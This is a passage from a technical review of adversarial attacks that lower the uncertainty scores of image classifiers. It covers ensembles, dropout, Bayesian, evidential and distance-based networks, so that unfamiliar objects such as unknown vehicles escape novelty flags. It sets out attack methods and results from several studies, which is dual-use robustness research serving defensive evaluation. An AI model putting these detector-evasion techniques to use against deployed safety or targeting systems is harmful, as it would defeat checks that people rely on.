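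In their second attempt, the researchers left the variance out. They drew a set of networks with different neurons switched off, held those networks fixed, and looked for an image that they would all assign to the same wrong class. If enough fixed networks misclassify the image this way, a newly drawn one probably will too. This worked 98 percent of the time.

Evading the detector did require larger changes to the image. On MNIST, the average change grew from a Euclidean length of 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew fivefold, to 1.1, but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and considered this the only one they had not completely broken. Some of the extra change may have gone into producing a wrong label, which their attacker had to do but an attacker with an unfamiliar vehicle does not.

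### How one change makes every prediction agree

In this example, an ensemble of five members chooses between two classes. The table shows the probability that each member gives to the first class for an unfamiliar object, before and after an attack. Entropy and mutual information are in nats, and the variance is summed over both classes.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five members | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 |
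| Average | 0.500 | 0.966 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.148 |
| Mutual information | 0.149 | 0.002 |
| Variance | 0.136 | 0.0002 |

With Carlini and Wagner's threshold of 0.02, the variance test flags the original image and accepts the attacked one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also reviews scores that compare the members in pairs. These scores are also zero when all members give the same probabilities, so a different formula for disagreement would not solve the problem.

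The attack has to move some members much further than others. The second member has to go from a probability of 0.2 to 0.96, so the gap between its raw scores for the two classes has to grow by 4.6, from −1.4 to 3.2. The first member only has to go from 0.9 to 0.97, which requires its gap to grow by 1.3. A single change to the image must do this for all five members at once, and how large that change needs to be depends on whether the members respond to the same pixels.

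Suppose that each of $N$ members is roughly linear near the image, that its gap must grow by $c$, and that its gradient has length $G$. If all the gradients point the same way, the shortest change that works has length

$$\|\delta\| = \frac{c}{G},$$

which is no more than for a single network. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, the attacker has to take a separate step of that length for each member, and the steps add up to

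$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{c}{G}.$$

Five completely independent members would therefore make the attack 2.2 times as difficult, and a hundred would make it ten times as difficult. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) proves the corresponding result for label attacks, showing that the vulnerability of an ensemble of $N$ members falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ if their gradients are independent.

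Ensemble members that learn from the same data are not independent. An image that fools one network often fools another, even when the two had different training data, and Carlini and Wagner found that 90 percent of their MNIST attacks on the dropout detector also worked on a second network of this kind. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) shows an example where a deep ensemble is uncertain only along the boundary between the classes and confident everywhere else, because its members are too alike. The attacker then only has to move the image away from the boundary. The paper promotes a rival, distance-based method, so the example may have been chosen because it is unfavorable to ensembles.

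The choice of loss affects which members move first. Write $g_m$ for the gap of member $m$ and $p_m$ for its probability of the favoured class. The gradient of the stabilising loss is

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = -\frac{1}{N\bar p}\sum_{m=1}^{N} p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla g_m .$$

A member at 0.4 gets a weight of 0.24, but a member at 0.001, which is confident in the other class, gets a weight of only 0.001. The attack may therefore leave that second member still confident in the other class. Carlini and Wagner's second attack avoided this by using each network's raw outputs separately.

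### A five-member ensemble against dropout

Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout networks under attacks that did not have to change the label. They trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, along with other networks that had dropout rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent. They also added dropout to ordinary networks after training. They used 30 sampled predictions for each attack step and 100 to measure the result.

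On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar to the networks, the ensemble had about the same variance before the attacks as the networks trained with dropout. At a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to an absolute value of about one millionth for the ensemble and one ten-thousandth for the dropout networks. Networks with dropout added after training started with a higher variance, which was harder to bring to zero. A threshold for flagging images by their variance would separate one millionth from one ten-thousandth only if it lay between them.

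The more relevant test mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Every answer to a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 40 percent before any rejection. A perfect flag would reject the 900 unfamiliar images first, while a completely inverted flag would reject the 600 familiar images first, and accuracy on the rest would be zero.

Without an attack, all the methods detected the unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the attack was allowed to change those images more, the methods eventually rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Dropout resisted the attack best and the ensemble worst, which surprised Ledda and colleagues because ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates.

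They did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the attacker knows all five members of the ensemble and only has to make those five agree. Dropout samples new versions of the network for every image, so the change also has to work on versions the attacker never saw. Carlini and Wagner gave a similar reason why the dropout detector was hard to defeat.

### Would a larger ensemble do better?

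Ledda and colleagues suggested that an ensemble with more than five members might be more robust, though it would need more computation. The square-root rule implies that the gain would be modest. Even if all the members' gradients were independent, going from five members to ten would make an attack at most 41 percent harder, and making it twice as hard would take twenty members.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) provides the closest measurement, from tests on ImageNet with ensembles of three, five and ten networks. Its attack leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes the ensemble less confident about correct answers and more confident about wrong ones. Larger ensembles were more resilient, and even three networks did better than one. But at a perturbation budget of 0.005, just over 1/255, the error rate averaged over all confidence thresholds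 still grew about eightfold. All the images were familiar, so this is indirect evidence about unfamiliar vehicles.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018) similarly found that strong attackers succeeded with label attacks against ordinary ensembles. The ensembles became robust only after adversarial training that treated all the members as one model.

### Bayesian networks and attacked unfamiliar images

The failure of Monte Carlo dropout might not carry over to better Bayesian methods. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested dropout alongside three of them:

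- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws sets of weights from what would, with enough computation, be exactly the right distribution. It is so slow that they could only use it on a network with about 100,000 weights.
- Parameter-space variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights.
- Function-space variational inference fits a distribution to the functions that the network can compute. Feng and colleagues describe it as the state of the art among approximations.

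Half of each test set was familiar and half unfamiliar. Networks trained on MNIST digits had to detect pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, those trained on FashionMNIST had to detect digits, and those trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers from SVHN. Feng and colleagues attacked only the unfamiliar half, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent to lower the entropy and sampling ten sets of weights at each step.

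The metric was average selective accuracy, which is computed by rejecting the most uncertain 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99 percent of the images, taking the accuracy on the rest each time, and averaging these accuracies. Every answer to an unfamiliar image counts as wrong, and an uninformative uncertainty score gives about 50 percent.

The lowest possible value comes from a score that rejects all the familiar images first. Feng and colleagues put this floor at 12.5 percent, which assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line from 50 percent to zero. The true curve is slightly different. After rejecting a share $r$ of all images, the accuracy on the rest is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$, and the average is

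$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr = 0.5-0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.153 .$$

The minimum is therefore about 15.3 percent, or slightly less if the network also mislabels some familiar images. The same calculation gives a maximum of 84.7 percent. The table shows average selective accuracy in percent.

| Training data and budget | Method | No attack | One step | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
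| | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| | Parameter-space inference | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| | Function-space inference | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, 0.1 | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| | Parameter-space inference | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
| | Function-space inference | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Monte Carlo dropout | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
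| | Parameter-space inference | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| | Function-space inference | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored about as low as possible. Practically every attacked house number had lower entropy than every ordinary CIFAR-10 image, so sending the more uncertain half of the images to an analyst would have sent almost only familiar objects. The attack was also allowed much smaller pixel changes than on MNIST, where each pixel could change by almost a third of the range from black to white.

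The dropout result seems to conflict with that of Ledda and colleagues, who found dropout the most robust method at the same budget. The dropout rate may explain part of the difference. Feng and colleagues used 10 percent, whereas Ledda and colleagues showed results for 30 percent, which makes the sampled networks differ more. The two studies also used different unfamiliar images and different measures.

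Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did clearly better than the approximations, though still worse than random rejection. It's unclear how much of that advantage would remain under a stronger attack, because ten samples per step may not represent the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo distribution well. Feng and colleagues saw no need to use more. It's also unknown how larger networks would fare, because training them this way takes a supercomputer.

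The one-step attack hardly affected the CIFAR-10 networks, so a test using only that attack would have made them look robust. The same caution applies to the ensemble results of Zeng and colleagues, who also used a one-step attack. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, an ensemble trained on MNIST rejected 44 percent of unfamiliar letters before the attack and 26 percent afterwards. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 rejected 53 percent of house numbers before the attack and 43 percent afterwards (39 percent in another table in the paper).

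When Zeng and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 attack budget from 0.016 to 0.031 and then 0.063, the share of house numbers the ensemble rejected rose to 59 and then 76 percent. They concluded that different datasets have different optimal budgets. But a larger budget still allows small changes, so a stronger attack could not have done worse as the budget grew. The attack's single step probably overshot, and the figures understate how vulnerable the ensemble was.

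### The dispute over inherent robustness

Before 2024, a number of papers took for granted that Bayesian networks are robust to attack without special training. Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several of these claims and found that the apparent robustness came from mistakes in the experiments.

All of them mistakenly applied softmax twice. Standard attack software is designed to apply softmax to a network's raw outputs, but a Bayesian network averages probabilities, which have already been through softmax. A second softmax flattens the output, turning probabilities of 1 and 0 for two classes into 0.73 and 0.27. The attack then optimizes a distorted objective, which makes it weaker than it should be.

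Smith and Gal (2018) reported that epistemic uncertainty from dropout helps detect label attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found two further errors in the code. The network normalised its internal values with statistics from the current batch of images, and because clean, attacked and noisy images came in separate batches, those statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to. The code also capped the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although they ranged up to 255. This left nearly identical images with very low uncertainty, which made the detector look better than it was.

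With the errors corrected, the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total entropy. Feng and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own Bayesian networks. A 40-step label attack that ignored uncertainty reduced average selective accuracy from about 99 percent on clean CIFAR-10 images to between 20 and 23 percent on a mix of clean and attacked images.

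Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) claimed that Bayesian networks keep their accuracy under label attacks. On MNIST, they reported 97.0 percent accuracy under a 40-step attack for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8 percent for parameter-space inference. In the re-evaluation, accuracy was 2.2 percent and 0.07 percent, respectively.

Here the main problem was vanishing gradients. The networks' raw outputs were so large that the computed gradient was exactly zero for many images, so the attack never changed those images. The code also weakened the attack by averaging the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. Feng and colleagues divided the raw outputs by 100 to compute the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

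Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed an extra training term to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the networks' average, and it used steps thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, accuracy under a 15-step attack was 3.6 percent in the original setting and 0.04 percent after correction.

Feng and colleagues found that Bayesian networks did no better than ordinary ones in their tests of label attacks. Under a 40-step attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 4.2 and 5.3 percent for the three Bayesian methods and 4.7 percent for an ordinary network.

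The theory of Carbone and colleagues starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. The training data determines how a network's output changes along the sheet, but not off it. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the Bayesian distribution would include networks whose output rises in a given direction off the sheet, balanced by others whose output falls. The average slope would be zero, so a gradient attack would have nothing to follow. Feng and colleagues accept this argument in the infinite limit but doubt that it describes the networks people actually train.

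Even if it did, it would do little to protect a novelty flag. The argument applies to images on the sheet, and an unfamiliar vehicle is probably not on it. The argument also concerns the slope at the original image, but an attacker can move a finite distance from that image and then follow any slope there.

A 2025 study by Arce and colleagues supports the findings of Feng and colleagues. In an experiment with digits and letters, the researchers also kept only the images with the lowest entropy, as an operator using an uncertainty flag would. After the attack, accuracy on the retained images dropped sharply at every entropy threshold.

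*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains its Bayesian networks on attacked inputs rather than relying on inherent robustness. One of its test attacks is a two-stage method from Feng and colleagues that first changes the predicted label and then lowers the uncertainty. The paper measures accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer, but neither measure tests whether the network would flag an object that belongs to none of its classes.

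## Evidential and distance-based networks under attack

Evidential and distance-based networks compute their uncertainty score in a single forward pass, so an attacker has to fool only one network rather than the several in an ensemble. The single pass also makes them attractive for military use. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which introduced evidential networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) applies them to detecting hostile drones, on the grounds that ensembles and dropout are too slow for real-time use.

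### How evidence becomes an uncertainty score

An evidential network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Four formulas turn the evidence into class probabilities and an uncertainty score $u$:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. With no evidence, $S$ equals $K$ and $u$ is 1. As evidence accumulates, $u$ falls towards 0. The table shows example values for three classes. Its last column gives the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, another common score, which can be negative and is highest when the distribution is flat.

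| Evidence | $S$ | Probability of class 1 | $u$ | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 0.77 | −0.74 |
| 40, 0.3, 0.2 | 43.5 | 0.94 | 0.07 | −5.14 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 123 | 0.33 | 0.02 | −3.64 |

The second row could represent an unfamiliar vehicle, which the novelty flag should catch. An attacker needs to increase only one of the three outputs to turn the second row into the third.

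How hard that is depends partly on the function that keeps evidence non-negative. If the network takes the exponential of its raw output, $z$, raising the evidence from 0.4 to 40 requires $z$ to grow by 4.6. With softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, it has to grow by about 41, because softplus is nearly equal to $z$ when $z$ is large. But an attacker only has to lower $u$ enough for the system to accept the input. If the system accepts $u$ up to 0.3, evidence of 6.5 for the first class is enough, and $z$ has to grow by 2.8 with the exponential or 7.2 with softplus.

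The last row shows a weakness that softmax confidence doesn't have. Evidence for every class lowers $u$ even though the classes are tied. This is deliberate, because a familiar but ambiguous object should have low epistemic uncertainty, but it also lets an attacker lower $u$ by adding evidence for any class. A system that checks only $u$ would accept this object and pick one of the three classes arbitrarily.

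### Four Dirichlet-based models under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran the first large study of attacks on models of this kind. They compared four, all of which output a Dirichlet distribution:

- EvNet is the evidential network of 2018. Its training minimises the expected squared error between the true label and the class probabilities.
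- PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, for which it learns to output a flat distribution.
- DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions with one network.
- PostNet, the posterior network, estimates how densely the training images of each class fill the region around an image's features, and derives the evidence from that density.

The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers from SVHN. PriorNet used CIFAR-100 for its unfamiliar training images, so it had not trained on house numbers either. The attack changed only the house numbers, using projected gradient descent to lower the differential entropy. The radius is the maximum Euclidean length of the change. The table shows AUC-PR in percent for separating the two sets.

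| Radius | EvNet | PostNet | DDNet | PriorNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.4 |
| 0.1 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 72.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.2 | 46.5 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 30.7 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.0 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| 2.0 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| 4.0 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

At a radius of 1.0, DDNet and PriorNet both fell to 15.4, the lowest AUC-PR possible when 28 percent of the test images count as positives. Their rankings were inverted: almost every attacked house number scored as more familiar than an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. EvNet did no better than chance, which would give an AUC-PR of about 28.

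If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each of its 3,072 values by 0.018, or between four and five of the 255 steps. DDNet had the best score without an attack but was the first to reach the floor, so performance on ordinary unfamiliar images did not predict performance on attacked ones. PriorNet's extra training images did not protect it. In 2019, Malinin reported in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* that attacks which both changed the label and escaped detection took more computation against specially trained prior networks than against networks with dropout or ordinary adversarial training. The extra computation only delays an attacker, and the prior networks in that test had a form of adversarial training that those in the table lacked.

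Kopetzki and colleagues also ran the reverse attack, which raises the uncertainty of familiar images and leaves the house-number images unchanged. At a radius of 1.0, AUC-PR fell to between 15.6 and 17.9 for all four models. Detection also deteriorated when they used mutual information or the total $S$ as the score instead of differential entropy. It deteriorated under weaker attacks too, including one that needs no gradient and keeps the most effective of ten random changes.

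PostNet's results on Sensorless Drive, a table of electric motor measurements with some classes held back as unfamiliar, look like an exception. Its AUC-PR fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at a radius of 0.5. It then rose to 82.6 at 2.0 and 99.4 at 4.0, while the other three models stayed below 37. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density estimate is responsible. Density estimates work better on tables than on images, and these measurements, unlike pixels, have no upper or lower limit.

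PostNet is no safer when larger changes are allowed, because the radius is a maximum. An attacker allowed 4.0 can still use the change of length 0.5 that lowered the score to 32.1. The score of 99.4 probably means that the search failed to find an effective change, perhaps because its steps moved the measurements far from all the training data, where PostNet's uncertainty is high in every direction.

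### Label attacks on the same models

Label attacks also change these models' uncertainty, although they don't target it. Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether differential entropy could tell attacked CIFAR-10 images from the originals, measured by AUC-PR, where chance is 50 percent and the lowest possible score is about 31. PostNet scored 66.9 at a radius of 0.2, then fell to 32.9 at 1.0 and 31.2 at 4.0. DDNet's scores followed the same pattern. In dropout networks and ensembles, uncertainty also rises and then falls as an attack moves an image across the boundary between two classes. Charpentier's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024), includes the study and shows an attacked photograph of a frog classified as a deer or a bird, with at least as much evidence as the original.

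The 2018 paper listed resistance to adversarial perturbations as one of the two main strengths of evidential networks, and newer papers still report favourable results. *AEGIS* (2026) found that five kinds of attack, including projected gradient descent and patches, consistently raised the entropy of an evidential classifier. An overconfidence attack lowers entropy, so the rise suggests that these attacks had a different objective. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an opponent who tries to lower its entropy.

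Robustness also depends on the training penalty that most evidential networks apply to evidence for wrong classes. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) tested a one-step attack on CIFAR-100 and found that without this penalty, uncertainty $u$ stayed low as the attack grew stronger. Some penalty strengths also made adversarial training of such networks ineffective.

### What robust training and smoothing achieved

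In the first version of their study, Kopetzki and colleagues retrained the models on images altered by random noise, label attacks or uncertainty attacks. They evaluated the models with certificates so that the results would not depend on one particular attack. A certificate is a proof that no small change to an image would move it across a threshold, which they set for each model. To obtain the certificates, they added noise to the unattacked test images many times. The table gives the percentage of images that the model placed on the correct side of the threshold with a certificate, first for familiar images and then for unfamiliar ones, at a noise level of 0.2.

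| Training | EvNet | PostNet | DDNet | PriorNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58 / 48 | 22 / 99 | 89 / 9 | 98 / 0 |
| Random noise | 57 / 74 | 52 / 93 | 58 / 88 | 1 / 99 |
| Label attacks | 84 / 8 | 51 / 45 | 34 / 62 | 0 / 100 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 23 / 92 | 6 / 100 | 4 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

Training on uncertainty attacks appears to make all four models good at detecting unfamiliar objects, but they do it by flagging nearly everything, so they would also refer almost every familiar vehicle to an operator. The error can also go in the other direction. At a noise level of 0.5, PriorNet with the same training had certificates for all the familiar images and none of the unfamiliar ones. Noise training gave the most even results, but Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting that did equally well on both kinds of image.

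They also counted images certified as wrong, which the model put on the wrong side of the threshold with a proof that no small change would correct the error. They consider these worse than adversarial examples. At the same noise level, the share rose from 37 percent with ordinary training to 74 percent after uncertainty-attack training for EvNet, from 10 to 96 percent for DDNet and from 2 to 100 percent for PriorNet. These percentages and the certified-correct percentages for familiar images add up to nearly 100 in every case, so the wrong images must be false alarms, familiar images that the models flagged as unfamiliar. Accepting an unfamiliar object as familiar is a more important error for a novelty flag, and PriorNet's score of 98 and 0 after ordinary training suggests that this happened too.

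In the final version, from 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues were more hopeful. They reported that adversarial training has only a minor effect but that median smoothing makes the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the model's uncertainty for each copy and uses the median.

The smoothed results in Charpentier's thesis are less encouraging. For attacked house-number images and a radius of 0.5 or more, AUC-PR was between 44.5 and 62.4. Half the test images were unfamiliar, so random scoring would get 50. Some of the apparent gain over the unsmoothed models comes from this mix, since the floor of 15.4 in the unsmoothed tests implies a chance level of about 28. The guaranteed minimum for the smoothed models was at most 31.7, barely above the lowest possible value. In a retrospective, Charpentier calls the improvements small and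 the robustness of uncertainty estimates an unsolved problem. More recent work, such as *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), returns to adversarial training for evidential networks.

### Whether evidence measures epistemic uncertainty

Another criticism is that evidential scores are not sound estimates of epistemic uncertainty, even without an attack. Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, observe that the training data contain no correct value for this uncertainty, because a label gives only the right class and not how uncertain the network should be. Most methods have settings that directly raise or lower the uncertainty, which makes the result "arbitrary to a large extent".

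Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, made the objection more exact. As a standard of comparison, they proposed the spread of an ordinary network's predictions for the same image when it is retrained repeatedly, each time on a new training set of the same size. This spread is the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and an evidential network should reproduce it in one pass. They proved that the usual training methods don't achieve this in general.

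The reason depends on the loss. The Dirichlet parameters (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) both give the class probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but $u$ is 0.75 for the first and 0.0075 for the second. A loss that depends only on the average class probabilities rates the two equally, so the amount of evidence is left to chance. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples with such a loss and got widely different amounts of evidence.

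EvNet's loss averages the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution instead. With $y$ as the vector that has 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it works out as

$$\|y-\hat p\|^2+\frac{1-\|\hat p\|^2}{S+1}.$$

The second term of the loss is 0.125 for the parameters (2, 1, 1) and 0.0016 for (200, 100, 100). For any given class probabilities, more evidence always lowers the loss, so a network that minimized it would have infinite evidence, however little data it trained on. In the experiments with this type of loss, the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

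A penalty that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards a flat one stops the growth. But Jürgens and colleagues showed that the penalty's strength, which the developer chooses, then fixes an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of uncertainty for the training data. They tried strengths from 0 to 0.5 on a simple problem with one input and two classes. None brought the evidential network close to the standard, either in regions with training data or in regions without.

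Defenders can reply that a novelty flag only needs to score unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones, even if the amounts are wrong. Jürgens and colleagues concede that this probably explains why evidential networks do well on such tests, and suspect that the scores work as estimates of how dense the training data are in feature space. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues (2024) similarly interpret the networks as energy-based OOD detectors. They point out that epistemic uncertainty should vanish with infinite data, but these scores don't. The connection to energy is clearest with exponential evidence, because the logarithm of the total evidence is then $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, a standard familiarity score that one can compute from the raw outputs $z_k$ of any classifier.

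This reply is fair for unfamiliar objects that nobody has altered, but it doesn't help under attack, because it defends only the order of the scores, and the attack on EvNet reversed that order. If a score tracked the network's real lack of knowledge, there would be some reason to expect it to stay high on an altered image of an unknown vehicle. There is no such reason for a sum of raw outputs. The criticism also means that a threshold $\tau$ chosen for one network can't be carried over to a retrained one, since the amount of uncertainty depends on the penalty and sometimes on the training run.

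### Repairs that limit the evidence

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, attribute the excess evidence to a gap in the standard penalty. The penalty removes the true class before comparing the distribution with a flat one, so it limits the evidence for wrong classes but not for the right class. The network can then reduce its loss by enlarging its features and weights. Once it has learnt to do this, even random noise produces a great deal of evidence. According to Tang and colleagues, other recent variants have the same gap, including *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), which replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one.

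Their repair has two parts. The first is a loss derived from variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian calculation, in which the penalty covers all classes. The derivation is also an answer to the charge that evidential training lacks a probabilistic basis, though the strength of the penalty remains a setting that the developer picks. The second part replaces the last layer. For each class the network learns a prototype vector $r_k$ and computes

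$$e_k=\mathrm{softplus}\big(\gamma\,(\cos(\hat x,r_k)-m)\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the image's feature vector and $\gamma$ and $m$ are a scale and a margin. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the evidence for a class can't exceed $\mathrm{softplus}(\gamma(1-m))$. The length of the feature vector no longer matters either, only its direction. This should block the simplest way to produce confidence, which is to enlarge the features.

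Capping the evidence does not by itself defend against an attack on the score. If $\gamma$ is 20 and $m$ is 0.5, the most evidence one class can get is 10, and with three classes and no evidence for the other two, $u$ is 0.23. The attacker's image can no longer reach 0.07, but neither can an image of a real T-72, so the operator has to set the threshold above 0.23. To get below that threshold, the attacker has to turn the feature vector towards one of the prototypes, and the cap does not affect how much the image must change to do this. Tang and colleagues report better results than earlier evidential networks in detecting OOD images and noise and in driving scenes, but none of these tests involves an opponent who optimises against the score.

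*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) ties the evidence to the density of the data. PostNet uses the same idea, and its AUC-PR fell from 81.8 to 21.8 under attack. Density in feature space is only as reliable as the features, which an attacker can change by altering the image.

### Distance to class centres and Gaussian processes

Distance-based networks make the dependence on features explicit. Zeng and colleagues tested three of them.

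Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) stores a centre $m_k$ for each class in feature space. It converts the distance $d_k$ between an image's features and the centre into a similarity,

$$s_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. The class with the highest similarity is the answer, and if even that similarity is low, the image is far from everything the network knows. At a distance of $3\sigma$ the similarity is 0.01. To raise it to 0.9, an attacker has to bring the features within $0.46\sigma$ of any one centre.

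Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) and the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replace the last layer with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the output for a new point from its similarity to known points, along with a variance that grows as the similarity fades. With a single training point, no noise and a similarity of $\exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$, the variance is

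$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

The variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. The model is therefore uncertain far from the data by construction, unlike ordinary ReLU networks. But the distance is measured between features, so an attack that moves the features from $2\ell$ to $0.5\ell$ away from the training point lowers the variance to 0.22, even if the image still plainly shows an unknown vehicle.

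Both methods constrain the earlier layers to keep distances in feature space meaningful. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input. In a residual block, which adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$, a limit of $c<1$ on the stretch of $g$ keeps the distance between two inputs within a range:

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The lower limit is meant to prevent feature collapse, where different images end up with the same features. The upper limit looks useful against attacks because it restricts how far a small change to the image can move the features.

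Over many layers, both limits become too loose to help much. In a network with eight such blocks and $c=0.95$, the distance could grow by a factor of 209 or shrink to less than a billionth of its original size. These are worst cases, but attackers search for them. Charpentier found that even without an attacker, such constraints don't consistently improve the detection of unfamiliar images and sometimes make it worse.

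PostNet's results are also relevant to the method of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), because both rely on density in feature space, although they train differently and use different density models.

### The attacks on DUQ, DUE and SNGP

Zeng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, then trained others on MNIST digits and tested them on letters from NotMNIST. They counted an image as rejected if no class had a confidence of at least 0.9. DUE samples from its Gaussian process, and one can't take a gradient directly through a random draw. Zeng and colleagues solved this with the method DUE uses in training, which draws the random numbers first and then scales them, so sampling alone doesn't prevent the attack.

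The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each network rejected. The budget is the largest change to any pixel.

| Test and budget | SNGP | DUQ | DUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, no attack | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.016 (about 4/255) | 2 | 72 | 81 |
| 0.031 (about 8/255) | 2 | 13 | 80 |
| 0.063 (about 16/255) | 0 | 4 | 82 |
| Letters, no attack | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 78 | 1 |
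| 0.2 | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 40 | 0 |

SNGP failed at the smallest attack budget on house numbers. DUQ still rejected 72 percent of those images at a budget of 0.016, but only 13 percent when the budget doubled. DUE did best of the three on house numbers and worst on letters, where it rejected 1 percent of the images after the attack. These results would not let an operator predict which of the three would resist attack on a new kind of image, let alone on radar.

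DUE's resistance on house numbers may also be partly an artefact of stopping the attack after ten steps. DUE's rejection rate stayed between 80 and 82 percent as the budget quadrupled, but average entropy kept falling, from 1.26 without an attack to 1.05, 0.98 and 0.93, so the attack was slowly making progress. Zeng and colleagues show one digit that DUE took for an airplane with about 50 percent confidence before the attack and over 90 percent after it. A longer search might have pushed many more images over the threshold.

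The deep ensembles in the same experiments can't be ranked against these three networks, because the ensembles faced an attack with only one step. Zeng and colleagues chose a one-step attack to match the one they used to adversarially train some of the ensembles.

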